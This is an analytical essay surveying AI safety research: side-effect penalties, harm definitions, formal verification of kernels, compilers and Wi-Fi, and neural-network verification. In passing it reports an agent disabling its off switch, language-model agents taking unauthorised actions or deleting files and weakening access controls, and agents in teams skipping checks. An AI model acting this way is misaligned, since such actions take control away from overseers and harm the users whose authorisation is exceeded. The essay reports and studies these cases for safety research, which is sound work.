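
A badly chosen baseline can be worse than no safety measure at all. Krakovna and colleagues compared these baselines in small grid worlds, where 1 was the best possible score and 0 meant the agent behaved as badly as in the table. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent using their measure scored 0 in the restaurant, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the second baseline, versions of the measure that accounted for how long it takes to reach a state scored 0 on the vase, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The third baseline worked well in both tests.

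Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give their agent a set of extra goals and penalize it for any action that changes how well it could pursue them, for better or worse, compared with doing nothing for one step. As few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious. This is the best evidence that a penalty can prevent harm without describing it, since random goals contain no information about what people value. The penalty probably works because damage such as a broken machine interferes with many goals at once.

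But the agent still disabled its off switch in one test. Suppose its only extra goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 point per step, and each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Someone will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it now is worth 250 points, and pausing first is worth 249 because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is the difference between the two, which is only 1 point. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen if the agent continued to do nothing, but this requires a model of the world.

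Nayebi's reversibility utility has the same need for a baseline, and so does Dalrymple's comparison with doing nothing.

Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then slowly lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that a single small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value, because news that the AI had achieved anything could change the world. A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), still finds many theoretical and practical problems in defining low impact, let alone achieving it.

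### Definitions of harm

Some researchers define harm directly, but their definitions include values. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility, below which a person counts as badly off. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares the outcome with the one a default action would have produced.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a patient has a utility of 0.6 after a treatment, would have had 0.8 without it, and the default utility is 0.5. If the default action is no treatment, the treatment did 0.2 of harm. It did no harm under the definition that uses a default utility, because 0.6 is above 0.5.

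But these definitions don't require a full account of what the patient wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm with a utility that takes only two values. If these are "alive" and "dead", the utility specifies no more than a single entry in a list of harms would.

### Asking the user

Another option is to count anything the user didn't authorise as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this definition to 11 language models, each given the same 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. An automatic check records whether the model reached the goal and whether it stayed within its authorisation. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous tasks and averaged 8.4% for the others. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the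 term "harmful success" for similar failures by coding agents, where the agent completes a harmless task but also, for example, deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls.

This definition does not require a general theory of harm, but someone has to decide what each instruction authorises. The benchmark's designers decided this in advance for 201 tasks. In ordinary use, an agent has to work it out from the instruction, and the high failure rate on ambiguous tasks suggests that this is the hard part.

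In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) wants AI to help users express their intentions as tests or formulas that a computer can check. Even "remove duplicates from this list" could mean turning 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4.

A system called TiCoder deals with this by generating several programs and looking for inputs on which their outputs differ. A user who wants the elements that two lists share might have to say whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering "no" eliminates every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The developers only had to judge examples, which is much easier than stating a general rule.

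Complete rules are hard even for experts. Reviewers rated a specification for the same task as "strong" although it required only two things:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- The result contains no duplicates.

An empty result always passes, much as a lift that never moves satisfies φ. An automated check found this gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and recording whether the specification rejected them. The corrected specification also requires the result to contain every shared element.

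AI can also write the specification. In a 2024 study that Lahiri describes, language models wrote conditions that each function's output should satisfy, and these conditions caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects. Today's models would probably do better, but Lahiri's main difficulty would remain, because only the user can confirm that a specification matches what they meant.

This makes the method much better at capturing intentions than at preventing harm, since the person harmed is often someone other than the person giving the instructions. A factory owner who asks an agent to cut the cost of waste disposal can truthfully confirm that the agent did what he meant, even if the waste ends up in his neighbour's river.

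### Chlipala's case for leaving people out

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds systems with machine-checked proofs, argued in 2026 that engineers should try to keep human values out of the top-level specification. He compares humans to a complex legacy system, the worst kind of thing to describe in a specification that correctness depends on. Human values did not evolve to be easy for computer programs to interpret. A complex specification also tends to make the program and its proof complex. If the proof has to cover the interaction between each pair of concerns, 10 concerns give 45 pairs and 1,000 give about 500,000.

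His remedy comes from verified software. The programming language C is hard to describe exactly, but engineers can verify a C program together with the compiler that translates it and the processor that runs it. The final theorem then describes only what the finished device does, without mentioning C. If the engineers made a mistake in describing C, either the proof fails or the mistake makes no difference to the theorem. Chlipala suggests that an AI could similarly build detailed models of people because they help with its overall goal, and nobody would have to trust those models.

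The comparison fails in one respect, because C can disappear from the theorem only if nobody cares about it for its own sake, and people do care what happens to them. If the overall goal doesn't protect people, a proof that the AI achieves it is still valid when the AI harms them along the way. Chlipala questions why humans should have a privileged place in the goals of powerful AI, and compares this to the old belief that the Earth was at the centre. He is right that a specification written 150 years ago might have left out most of humanity, but that is a reason to protect more people, and perhaps animals, not to remove people from the specification. He also accepts that engineers might not be able to write a suitable specification without mentioning people.

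His warning about complexity is convincing for a full objective, especially if human values have no short description, but it is much weaker for a short list of physical harms. A computer checking that everyone in a building is still alive has to recognise living people, but it doesn't need a theory of what they want.

One of Chlipala's own examples supports having such a list. An AI told to learn people's values first could harm them while it learns, for instance by manipulating their social media feeds to see how they react. People would need protection before the AI had an account of their values to follow.

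### Objectives, lists and limits

Arguments about whether anyone can specify harm often mix up a full objective with two smaller things, a list of harms to prevent and a tolerated level of risk. The attempts differ in which of these they need:

| Attempt | Ranking of outcomes | List of harms | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | None | Collisions that the car causes | A value for B and a limit on deaths per hour |
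| Side-effect penalties | Weights, if some changes matter more than others | None | No fixed limit, since a valuable enough task can justify any penalty |
| Definitions of harm | A utility, which can have just two values | Follows from the utility | Chosen separately |
| Intent formalization | None | Whatever the user rules out | The errors that the user is willing to leave unchecked |
| Chlipala's proposal | An overall goal that doesn't mention people | None | Depends on the goal |

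RSS shows that people can specify an important harm without specifying a full objective, but it doesn't show that they can do so for an AI whose work has no single dominant hazard.

Two experiments could help settle this. In the first, researchers would ask people with very different priorities to agree on a list of harms and a set of limits for a particular system. If they agree but still rank the permitted outcomes differently, they have specified harm for that system without settling what they want from it. They have not done so if every argument about the list turns into an argument about what the system is for.

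The second would look for gaps. Engineers would settle on a list for, say, an office assistant with access to email and files. People and AI systems would then search for actions that comply with the list but that those affected consider seriously harmful. After each round, the engineers would add the new kinds of harm to the list, and the next round would use a stronger AI. If the first round found 20 new kinds of harm, the second 6 and the third 1, a finite list would probably be enough for this job. If every round found about 20, the critics who think no list is enough would probably be right about this job. The engineers would also have to count how many harmless requests the list blocks, because a list that blocked all email would also leave fewer harms to find.

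## Do proved properties hold once systems are in use?

Forbidding the right harms achieves little if a system proved not to cause them does so anyway. A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, which may leave out real conditions such as limited memory, lost messages and mistakes by hurried programmers. The proofs for trains and aircraft are hard to judge by results because collisions are rare with or without them. Ordinary software provides a better test because attackers and testers have spent years trying to break a few proved programs and have recorded what they found.

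### An operating-system kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved that a small general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification allows. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states what happens when a program makes a request, such as asking for memory, but not how the kernel does it.
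2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated it from a prototype.
3. The C code is what actually runs, once a compiler has translated it.

They proved that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one can do. So, as long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The proof covers anything the programs running on the kernel might do, including attacking it, just as the lift's proof covered any button passengers might press.

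The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 on this kernel and 9 on reusable tools and libraries.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the code. Verification uncovered another 144. Many had simple causes, such as typing errors, but could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no device needed attention, but a line of code checked for zero.

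Changing a proved system can take a lot of work. When Klein and colleagues added a faster way for programs to reply to each other, they changed less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof. The new feature broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. A later proof, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, removed the need to trust the compiler by showing that the machine code matches the C. People still have to judge the specification for themselves. Klein and colleagues admit that their proof doesn't show that the kernel behaves as users expect, but they say mistakes in the abstract specification are easier to find because it is a third of the size of the C code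 and uses simpler concepts.

### Attackers on board a helicopter

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether proofs would withstand deliberate attack. DARPA gave professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles, along with all the source code and design documents. At the start, the attackers could take over a small quadcopter in flight. They told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew it themselves.

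Engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved that:

- it has no memory errors of the kind that attackers commonly exploit;
- it discards every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender;
- it eventually acts on every proper message that reaches it.

The last of these is a liveness property, and it needs the qualifier "that reaches it" because an attacker can still jam the radio. The attackers had another six weeks with the new version and failed to break in.

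The proofs were not the only reason for this. The original quadcopter had no security, so checking who sent each message might have been enough to stop the first attack. The second round was a harder test. The engineers put unproved camera software on the quadcopter's mission computer and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software. They then gave the attackers full administrator rights over the camera's side, as if a break-in had already succeeded. After six weeks, the attackers had not found a way to reach the critical software. In one test they attacked from the camera's side during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, also withstood the attackers, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

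The attackers had only six weeks, while a hostile government could work for years, and the rules excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. Still, the attackers had advantages that real ones rarely have. The engineers achieved this security without specifying what the helicopter was for. A proof that the camera can't interfere with the flight controls holds whether the helicopter is carrying out a rescue or attacking the wrong village.

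### A compiler under random tests

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the original program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ten compilers without such a proof.

Csmith generates random programs that each have only one correct result. It compiles each program with several compilers and runs the translations. If one translation prints a different result from the others, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong. In three years, its developers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

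CompCert had bugs too. It mistranslated this expression, for example:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, 4,294,967,295, and so evaluated the comparison as false. This error and five similar ones were in the front end, which reads the program. The proof didn't cover the front end at the time. Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions has room for a 16-bit number, which can go down to −32,768, but the description omitted this limit and CompCert produced −44,432. Another program, the assembler, caught the mistake before it could do any harm.

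Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in CompCert's middle end, the proved part that rearranges a program to make it faster. They had found middle-end mistranslations in every other compiler they tested, and 49 of the 79 bugs they found in GCC were in its middle end. CompCert's main developer responded to their reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's newest version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. This is better evidence for proof than a system that has never failed, because the proved and unproved compilers faced the same kind of test.

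### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service can survive if one of them fails. The proofs cover the protocols by which the computers agree on the data. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

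| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification doesn't require the system to carry out each request only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success if the theorem prover crashes. |
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erases its old backup before the new one is safely on disk. |

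In a demonstration, changing seven lines of IronFleet stopped it from recognising repeated requests, but it still passed verification. If a bank used this version, a customer could pay twice when a network fault caused a payment request to be sent twice. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness had never required the system to recognise repeated requests.

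IronFleet came with a prover that couldn't start because someone had packaged it with incompatible files. Because of a bug, the build tool treated the crash as a success and approved every program, even one that asserted something false.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang, although these systems are meant to keep a service running. This code is only a few hundred lines long in each system. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests, aimed mainly at the boundary between proved and unproved code, that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

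The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols and found none. In a year of bug reports for four mature systems without proofs, they counted 555 bugs, of which 12 were protocol errors and 390 were in data storage and management tools. They warn against comparing bug counts between the two groups, because the mature systems are far larger and have many more users. Proofs about protocols had removed a difficult kind of bug, but one that made up only about 2% of the bugs in the mature systems.

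### Two sound proofs and a broken Wi-Fi network

When a laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this "four-way handshake" keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number is ever used twice with the same key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) considers both results sound. The network was nevertheless insecure, as Vanhoef showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. The attack, known as KRACK, works like this:

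1. The laptop receives the third message, sends the fourth message and then installs the key. It starts numbering its encrypted packets from the beginning.
2. An attacker between the laptop and the router blocks the fourth message.
3. The router gets no answer, so it sends the third message again, as the Wi-Fi standard requires.
4. The laptop installs the same key again and restarts its numbering. Its next packets reuse the old numbers.

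Reusing a number is dangerous because the key and the number together determine a stream of bits, and the laptop encrypts a message by flipping its bits wherever the stream has a 1. Suppose the stream is 0110. The laptop sends the message 1011 as 1101 and later uses the same stream to send 0010 as 0100. An attacker who can guess the first message compares 1011 with 1101, sees that the second and third bits flipped, and recovers the stream. Flipping the same bits in 0100 gives the second message, 0010. Guessing is often easy because much internet traffic begins in a standard way.

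The attack doesn't contradict either proof, because the attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate the router in the handshake. But the proof about the handshake doesn't model when the laptop installs the key, so it doesn't rule out the laptop installing it twice. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored repeated copies of the third message, which violated the standard but protected them from this version of the attack. Vanhoef found that every Wi-Fi device he tested was vulnerable to some version.

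### Would an account of goals have helped?

These failures fall into three groups, depending on whether the proof assumed something false about the machine, omitted a property people needed, or did not cover the code that failed. The table leaves out a few CompCert crashes for which Yang and colleagues give no cause.

| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | CompCert's two errors about the PowerPC processor, and one crash in Verdi, whose proof ignored the limit on memory |
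| Missing property | IronFleet's repeated requests, a check in a Chapar example program that tested the wrong variable, and KRACK |
| Unproved neighbour | Six errors in CompCert's front end, ten in the code connecting Verdi and Chapar to the network and disk, and three in IronFleet's tools |

Nineteen of the 25 failures were in unproved code around the proved code. A formal account of users' goals would have prevented none of these, because everyone involved already knew that a server shouldn't lose data and that −1 is less than 1. They hadn't proved that this code behaved accordingly. Such an account wouldn't have prevented the failures caused by wrong assumptions either. Verdi, for example, crashed when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind and another ran out of a certain kind of memory while listing the requests the first had missed. An account of users' goals wouldn't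 include the size of that memory.

The missing properties are less clear-cut. A full account of what Wi-Fi users want would include that strangers can't read their messages. Anyone trying to prove this for the handshake and the encryption together would have had to show that packet numbers never repeat, and would have found that they can. But that requirement alone would have been enough. One extra line would also have fixed IronFleet's specification. KRACK suggests choosing properties close to what people care about, since the key did stay secret and this didn't protect users.

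We can learn only a limited amount about human goals from this record, because testers looked for crashes, wrong results and leaked secrets, which almost everyone recognises as faults. They wouldn't have counted a server as faulty if it ran perfectly while its owner used it to deceive customers. The only real dispute about whether something was a fault concerned IronFleet's specification. For an AI that gives advice or negotiates contracts, such disputes would probably be much more common, and missing properties could make up a larger share of the failures.

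### Combining two proofs

KRACK is an example of a general difficulty. Engineers usually prove the parts of a large system separately, because a proof about everything at once is too hard, and then have to show that the parts work together. They use a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component comes with a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For components M₁ and M₂, with assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂, the simplest rule is:

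M₁ guarantees G₁ whenever A₁ holds

M₂ guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds

G₁ implies A₂

Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee G₂ whenever A₁ holds

Take the train from the earlier example, which travels at 40 m/s and must start braking when it has less than 1,060.3 m of track left. M₁ is an odometer that measures the remaining distance by counting turns of the wheels. M₂ is the brake controller. Their contracts are:

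| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Odometer | The wheels don't slide. | The reading is within 5 m of the true distance. |
| Brake controller | The reading is within 5 m of the true distance. | The train never passes the end of its track. |

The controller adds a 5 m margin and brakes whenever the reading is below 1,065.3 m. Otherwise, at least 1,060.3 m actually remain, so the old proof applies. The odometer guarantees what the controller assumes, so by the rule, the train stops in time if its wheels don't slide. Neither team had to study the other's design. The HACMS engineers checked contracts of this kind with a tool called AGREE.

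Now suppose the railway buys a cheaper odometer, which guarantees a reading within 50 m. Its proof is correct, and so is the controller's, but the third line of the rule is now false. With a reading of 1,066 m, the controller lets the train accelerate for another second, although only 1,016 m may be left. The train then brakes as hard as it can and still passes the end of its track at more than 8 m/s. KRACK has the same structure. The encryption assumes that packet numbers never repeat, but the handshake's guarantee that the key is secret doesn't imply this.

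A mismatch can be harder to see when one component affects another's assumption. Hard braking on wet rails can make the wheels slide. The odometer then counts too few turns and reports too much remaining track. Whether the wheels slide depends on what the controller does as well as on the weather, so the engineers have to show that the no-sliding assumption holds while both components are running.

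Components can also depend on each other in a circle. This is harmless for many safety properties. If two neighbours are polite today, and each stays polite as long as the other has been polite so far, neither will ever be rude. The same reasoning fails for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. If two companies each promise to pay eventually provided that the other does, both keep their promises even if neither ever pays.

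### Proving the whole stack together

Adam Chlipala thinks engineers can avoid many of these mismatches by proving more of the system at once. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he considers a program that tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmers' proof might assume that this returns a harmless default value. The compiler's proof might use a language definition in which such a read is an error that lets the compiler do anything, including delete the program's safety checks. The finished program could then be dangerous even if both proofs are correct.

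His remedy is again to prove the program, the compiler and the processor together, so that any mismatch that matters makes the proof fail. The only specifications left in the trusted base are then the top one, which states what the device should do, and the bottom one, which describes how its basic hardware behaves. Nobody has to trust the definition of the language in between, which may be as long as a book.

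Chlipala has worked on two small examples, an internet-controlled light bulb and a garage-door opener. A single proof covers all the light bulb's digital parts, from the application down to the processor. The garage-door opener's proof stops at the software but also covers a cryptographic protocol that lets only the holder of a secret key open or close the door.

This approach would have helped with many of the failures above. Proving CompCert's front end along with the rest removes the six errors there, and a proof that covered Verdi's backups would have failed until someone put the steps in the right order. A single proof of the handshake and the encryption would have exposed KRACK if its model of the attacker included blocking messages. The approach wouldn't have helped with IronFleet's repeated requests, because that gap was in the top specification. The garage door has such a gap too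 if its specification doesn't cover closing on someone standing underneath.

The method is also hard to apply to systems that no single team controls. Thousands of companies make Wi-Fi devices, and they won't all join one proof, so they need a shared contract, which makes the specification between the devices important again. The effort of changing seL4 also suggests that when every layer belongs to one proof, a new feature in one layer can require repairs in several others. Chlipala acknowledges that existing proofs assume perfect knowledge of the layer below, while AI agents will have to run on platforms that are uncertain or even hostile.

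### When the components are AI agents

The odometer works the same way whoever reads it, but an AI agent may behave differently in a team than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, it traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on.

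Suppose an agent working alone catches 90% of dangerous mistakes. Two such agents, checking independently, would together miss only 1%. But if each agent skips a random half of its checks, relying on the other agent to do them, each catches 45% of mistakes and together they miss about 30%. The team is then three times as likely to miss a mistake as one agent working alone, even though neither agent has become less capable.

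In contract terms, testing such an agent on its own establishes a guarantee under the unwritten assumption that no one else seems to be responsible. That assumption becomes false when the agent joins a team. Developers who certify agents one at a time and then combine them could rely on the guarantee without noticing that it no longer applies.

This wouldn't refute Chlipala's argument, because a proof about an agent would have to cover its behaviour in every situation its contract allows, including the presence of colleagues. But it would make his method harder to extend to such agents. Each layer of his stack has a written specification, even if nobody has to trust it. Nobody has an equivalent description of how a language model's diligence depends on the presence of colleagues, so the proof would lack an intermediate specification.

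Developers could write the division of work into the contracts, for example by making one named agent responsible for each check, but that wouldn't guarantee that the agent carries out the check. Engineers would still need an outside limit on what the team can do, like the barrier between the helicopter's camera and its flight controls.

### A fairer comparison

When Fonseca and colleagues' study appeared, Derek Jones objected on a system-safety mailing list that they had compared proved systems with the wrong alternative. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), he asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. In the seL4 project, verification found nine times as many defects as earlier use had, but it took 11 person-years of work on that kernel alone, and nobody knows what the same amount of expert testing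 would have found. If AI greatly reduces the work that proofs require, the answer to Jones's question could change.

A better experiment would give several teams the same task and budget, with half the teams spending the money on proofs and the rest on testing and review. Attackers who didn't know which systems had proofs would then get equal time with each. The teams would have to publish their assumptions and the exact boundary of the proved code beforehand, so that nobody could dismiss a failure as outside the proof.

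Records from ordinary use would help too. If 3,000 devices ran for a year without a violation, the calculation used for Nayebi's test runs would give 95% confidence that violations happen less than once per 1,000 years of operation. The calculation works for random faults but not for attacks, because all the devices run the same software, and someone who finds a way into one can quickly use it on the rest.

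Investigators would learn more about the role of human goals from the causes of failures than from their total number. If most failures continue to come from unproved components next to proved ones, and these failures become fewer as proofs cover more of each system, engineers can make progress without an account of what people want. If more failures come from missing properties as systems take on more open-ended work, investigators should record what each missing property would have had to cover. Ruling out KRACK would have required a property about packet numbers, while ruling out an AI adviser that obeys every written rule and still ruins a client might require one about what that client valued.

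## Can proofs cover systems that are learned rather than written?

People wrote seL4, CompCert and IronFleet, so a verifier who gets stuck on a line of code can ask what the line is for. In a neural network, training adjusts the parameters, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, until the outputs are good enough, so nobody picks any of these numbers for a reason that a proof could use.

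Some researchers prove properties of the network anyway. Others instead build formally verified components around it or check its outputs.

### Bounds for a network with two units

Most networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with two such units:

y = ReLU(2p − q) − ReLU(p + q − 1)

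The inputs p and q can be anything from 0 to 1, and the property to prove is y ≥ −0.6. The cheapest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each part separately:

1. 2p − q lies between −1 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2.
2. p + q − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore y is at least 0 − 1 = −1.

This bound is correct but too low to prove the property. The second unit outputs 1 only when p and q are both 1. In that case the first unit also outputs 1, so y is zero. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the two units as if they had separate inputs.

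A more careful method splits the problem according to whether the first unit is active:

- If it is inactive, 2p ≤ q. Then p is at most 0.5, so p + q − 1 is at most 0.5 and y is at least −0.5.
- If it is active, 2p ≥ q, and y is the smaller of 2p − q and p − 2q + 1. The former is never negative. The latter equals (2p − q)/2 + 1 − 3q/2, which is at least −0.5.

So y never falls below −0.5, and it reaches that value at p = 0.5 and q = 1. The property y ≥ −0.6 is true, although interval bounds could not prove it. If the property had been y ≥ −0.4, the same point would have been a counterexample.

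Splitting takes a lot of computation because every split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Practical tools therefore split only where quickly computed bounds fail, and they skip units that are always active or always inactive for the inputs being checked.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early tool of this kind, in 2017. It delays each split as long as possible. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 units, five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs the advice that the way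 is clear.

Reluplex took between seconds and days for each check, and some never finished. An annual competition still uses these networks but gives each tool only 116 seconds per check, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 cases, and in each one a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample. These are the results for four of the 13 tools:

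| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the cases. Vibecheck, which Anthropic's Claude wrote in two months under the direction of two researchers, came second. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries bounds that take little compute, without splitting. It still solved 46% of the cases, but relatively few of its answers were proofs.

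The last column of the table matters most for certification. If a tool reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. If a tool reports a proof, other people usually have to trust the tool, because the competition doesn't yet require proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal. Until then, the whole tool is part of the trusted base. The organisers look for unsound tools by including networks with counterexamples that the usual search methods miss.

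Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and different machines can round differently. A property that the proof establishes by only a tiny margin may therefore fail when the system runs.

### What the competition's properties cover

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. Its size makes proofs difficult, and engineers also need a property worth proving. The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels.

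As a substitute, most image benchmarks take a photograph that the network labels correctly and check whether the label stays the same however each pixel changes within a small limit. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained networks with a method that makes this easier to prove. With a limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255, one of these networks labelled 57% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 35% that no permitted change would alter the correct label. A sticker on a road sign could still fool the network, because the sticker changes a few pixels by much more than 8 steps.

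Another benchmark uses a second network to make up for the lack of a formula. This network generates images of the road ahead from five numbers. One is the distance to the next car, and the other four vary the scene. The property to be proved is that the first network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true one. Engineers can state this without mentioning pixels, but the proof covers only scenes that the second network can generate.

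Researchers have made little progress on verifying systems that handle text. In the competition's language benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to categorise the sentence. One use is detecting when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box around the lists of numbers, and try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording can fall outside the box. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are themselves hard to verify. For an image benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team shrank two of them to two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters.

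Proofs about neural networks can cover the control commands of small networks with physical inputs and the decisions of small filters. They don't yet cover the code, advice, persuasion or research that a large language model produces. Even if we could reliably read a model's beliefs, we would still need a proof about how the model uses them to cover these outputs.

Researchers could first test this strategy on a small language model and a property that a program can recognise, such as never printing a password that appears in the model's instructions. They would try to prove that the property holds for every request of up to 20 tokens, the word fragments that such models read. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ requests of exactly 20 tokens, so the proof method would have to handle huge groups of requests at once. If it succeeded, and the largest model it could handle then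 grew faster than the models people use, the strategy could eventually work for general-purpose AI.

### Why no checker can be sound, complete and fast

Better tools won't remove the cost of splitting altogether, because networks can encode hard logic puzzles. Suppose that a, b and c must each be 0 or 1, and that one rule of the puzzle is "a or b or not c". The unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the rule is broken and 0 if it holds. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between. A network can add up such terms for every rule and every variable, so its output is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the output is always above zero then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

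Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, builds a general result on this. Agarwal imagines a checker that examines an AI system and declares it "aligned" or "unaligned" over an open-ended range of inputs. Such a checker can't be sound, complete and fast at the same time. There are two theorems:

- A sound and complete checker can't be fast. For ordinary ReLU networks, this follows from the difficulty of the puzzles. For systems that can run any program whatever, no checker is certain even to finish, much as Nayebi found for off switches. Agarwal points out that today's language models are not in this class, because they have a fixed limit on their input and round their numbers.
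- A sound and fast checker can't be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs.

Agarwal's example for the second theorem is a system that takes an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the input is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those two values, so a checker that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same nine outputs from both. A sound checker must reject the misaligned system, where θ = 0.06, so it must also reject the aligned one.

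This argument assumes that the checker only runs the system and looks at its outputs. A checker that reads θ can tell the two apart immediately. Computing interval bounds also uses a network's parameters, which is how three lines of arithmetic could cover infinitely many values of p and q. The second theorem therefore limits testing much more than it limits proof. The first theorem alone still rules out a checker with all three qualities.

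Agarwal also trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. Interval bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but failed for boxes covering 64% or more. However, the network was right at only 95% of the points in a test grid, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square. If it does, no sound method could have proved that the rule holds for the whole square.

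None of this prevents engineers from using a sound and fast checker that rejects some good systems. Suppose that a company deploys a network only if interval bounds prove y ≥ −0.6. The two-unit network fails, although it has the property. The developers can then change a weight:

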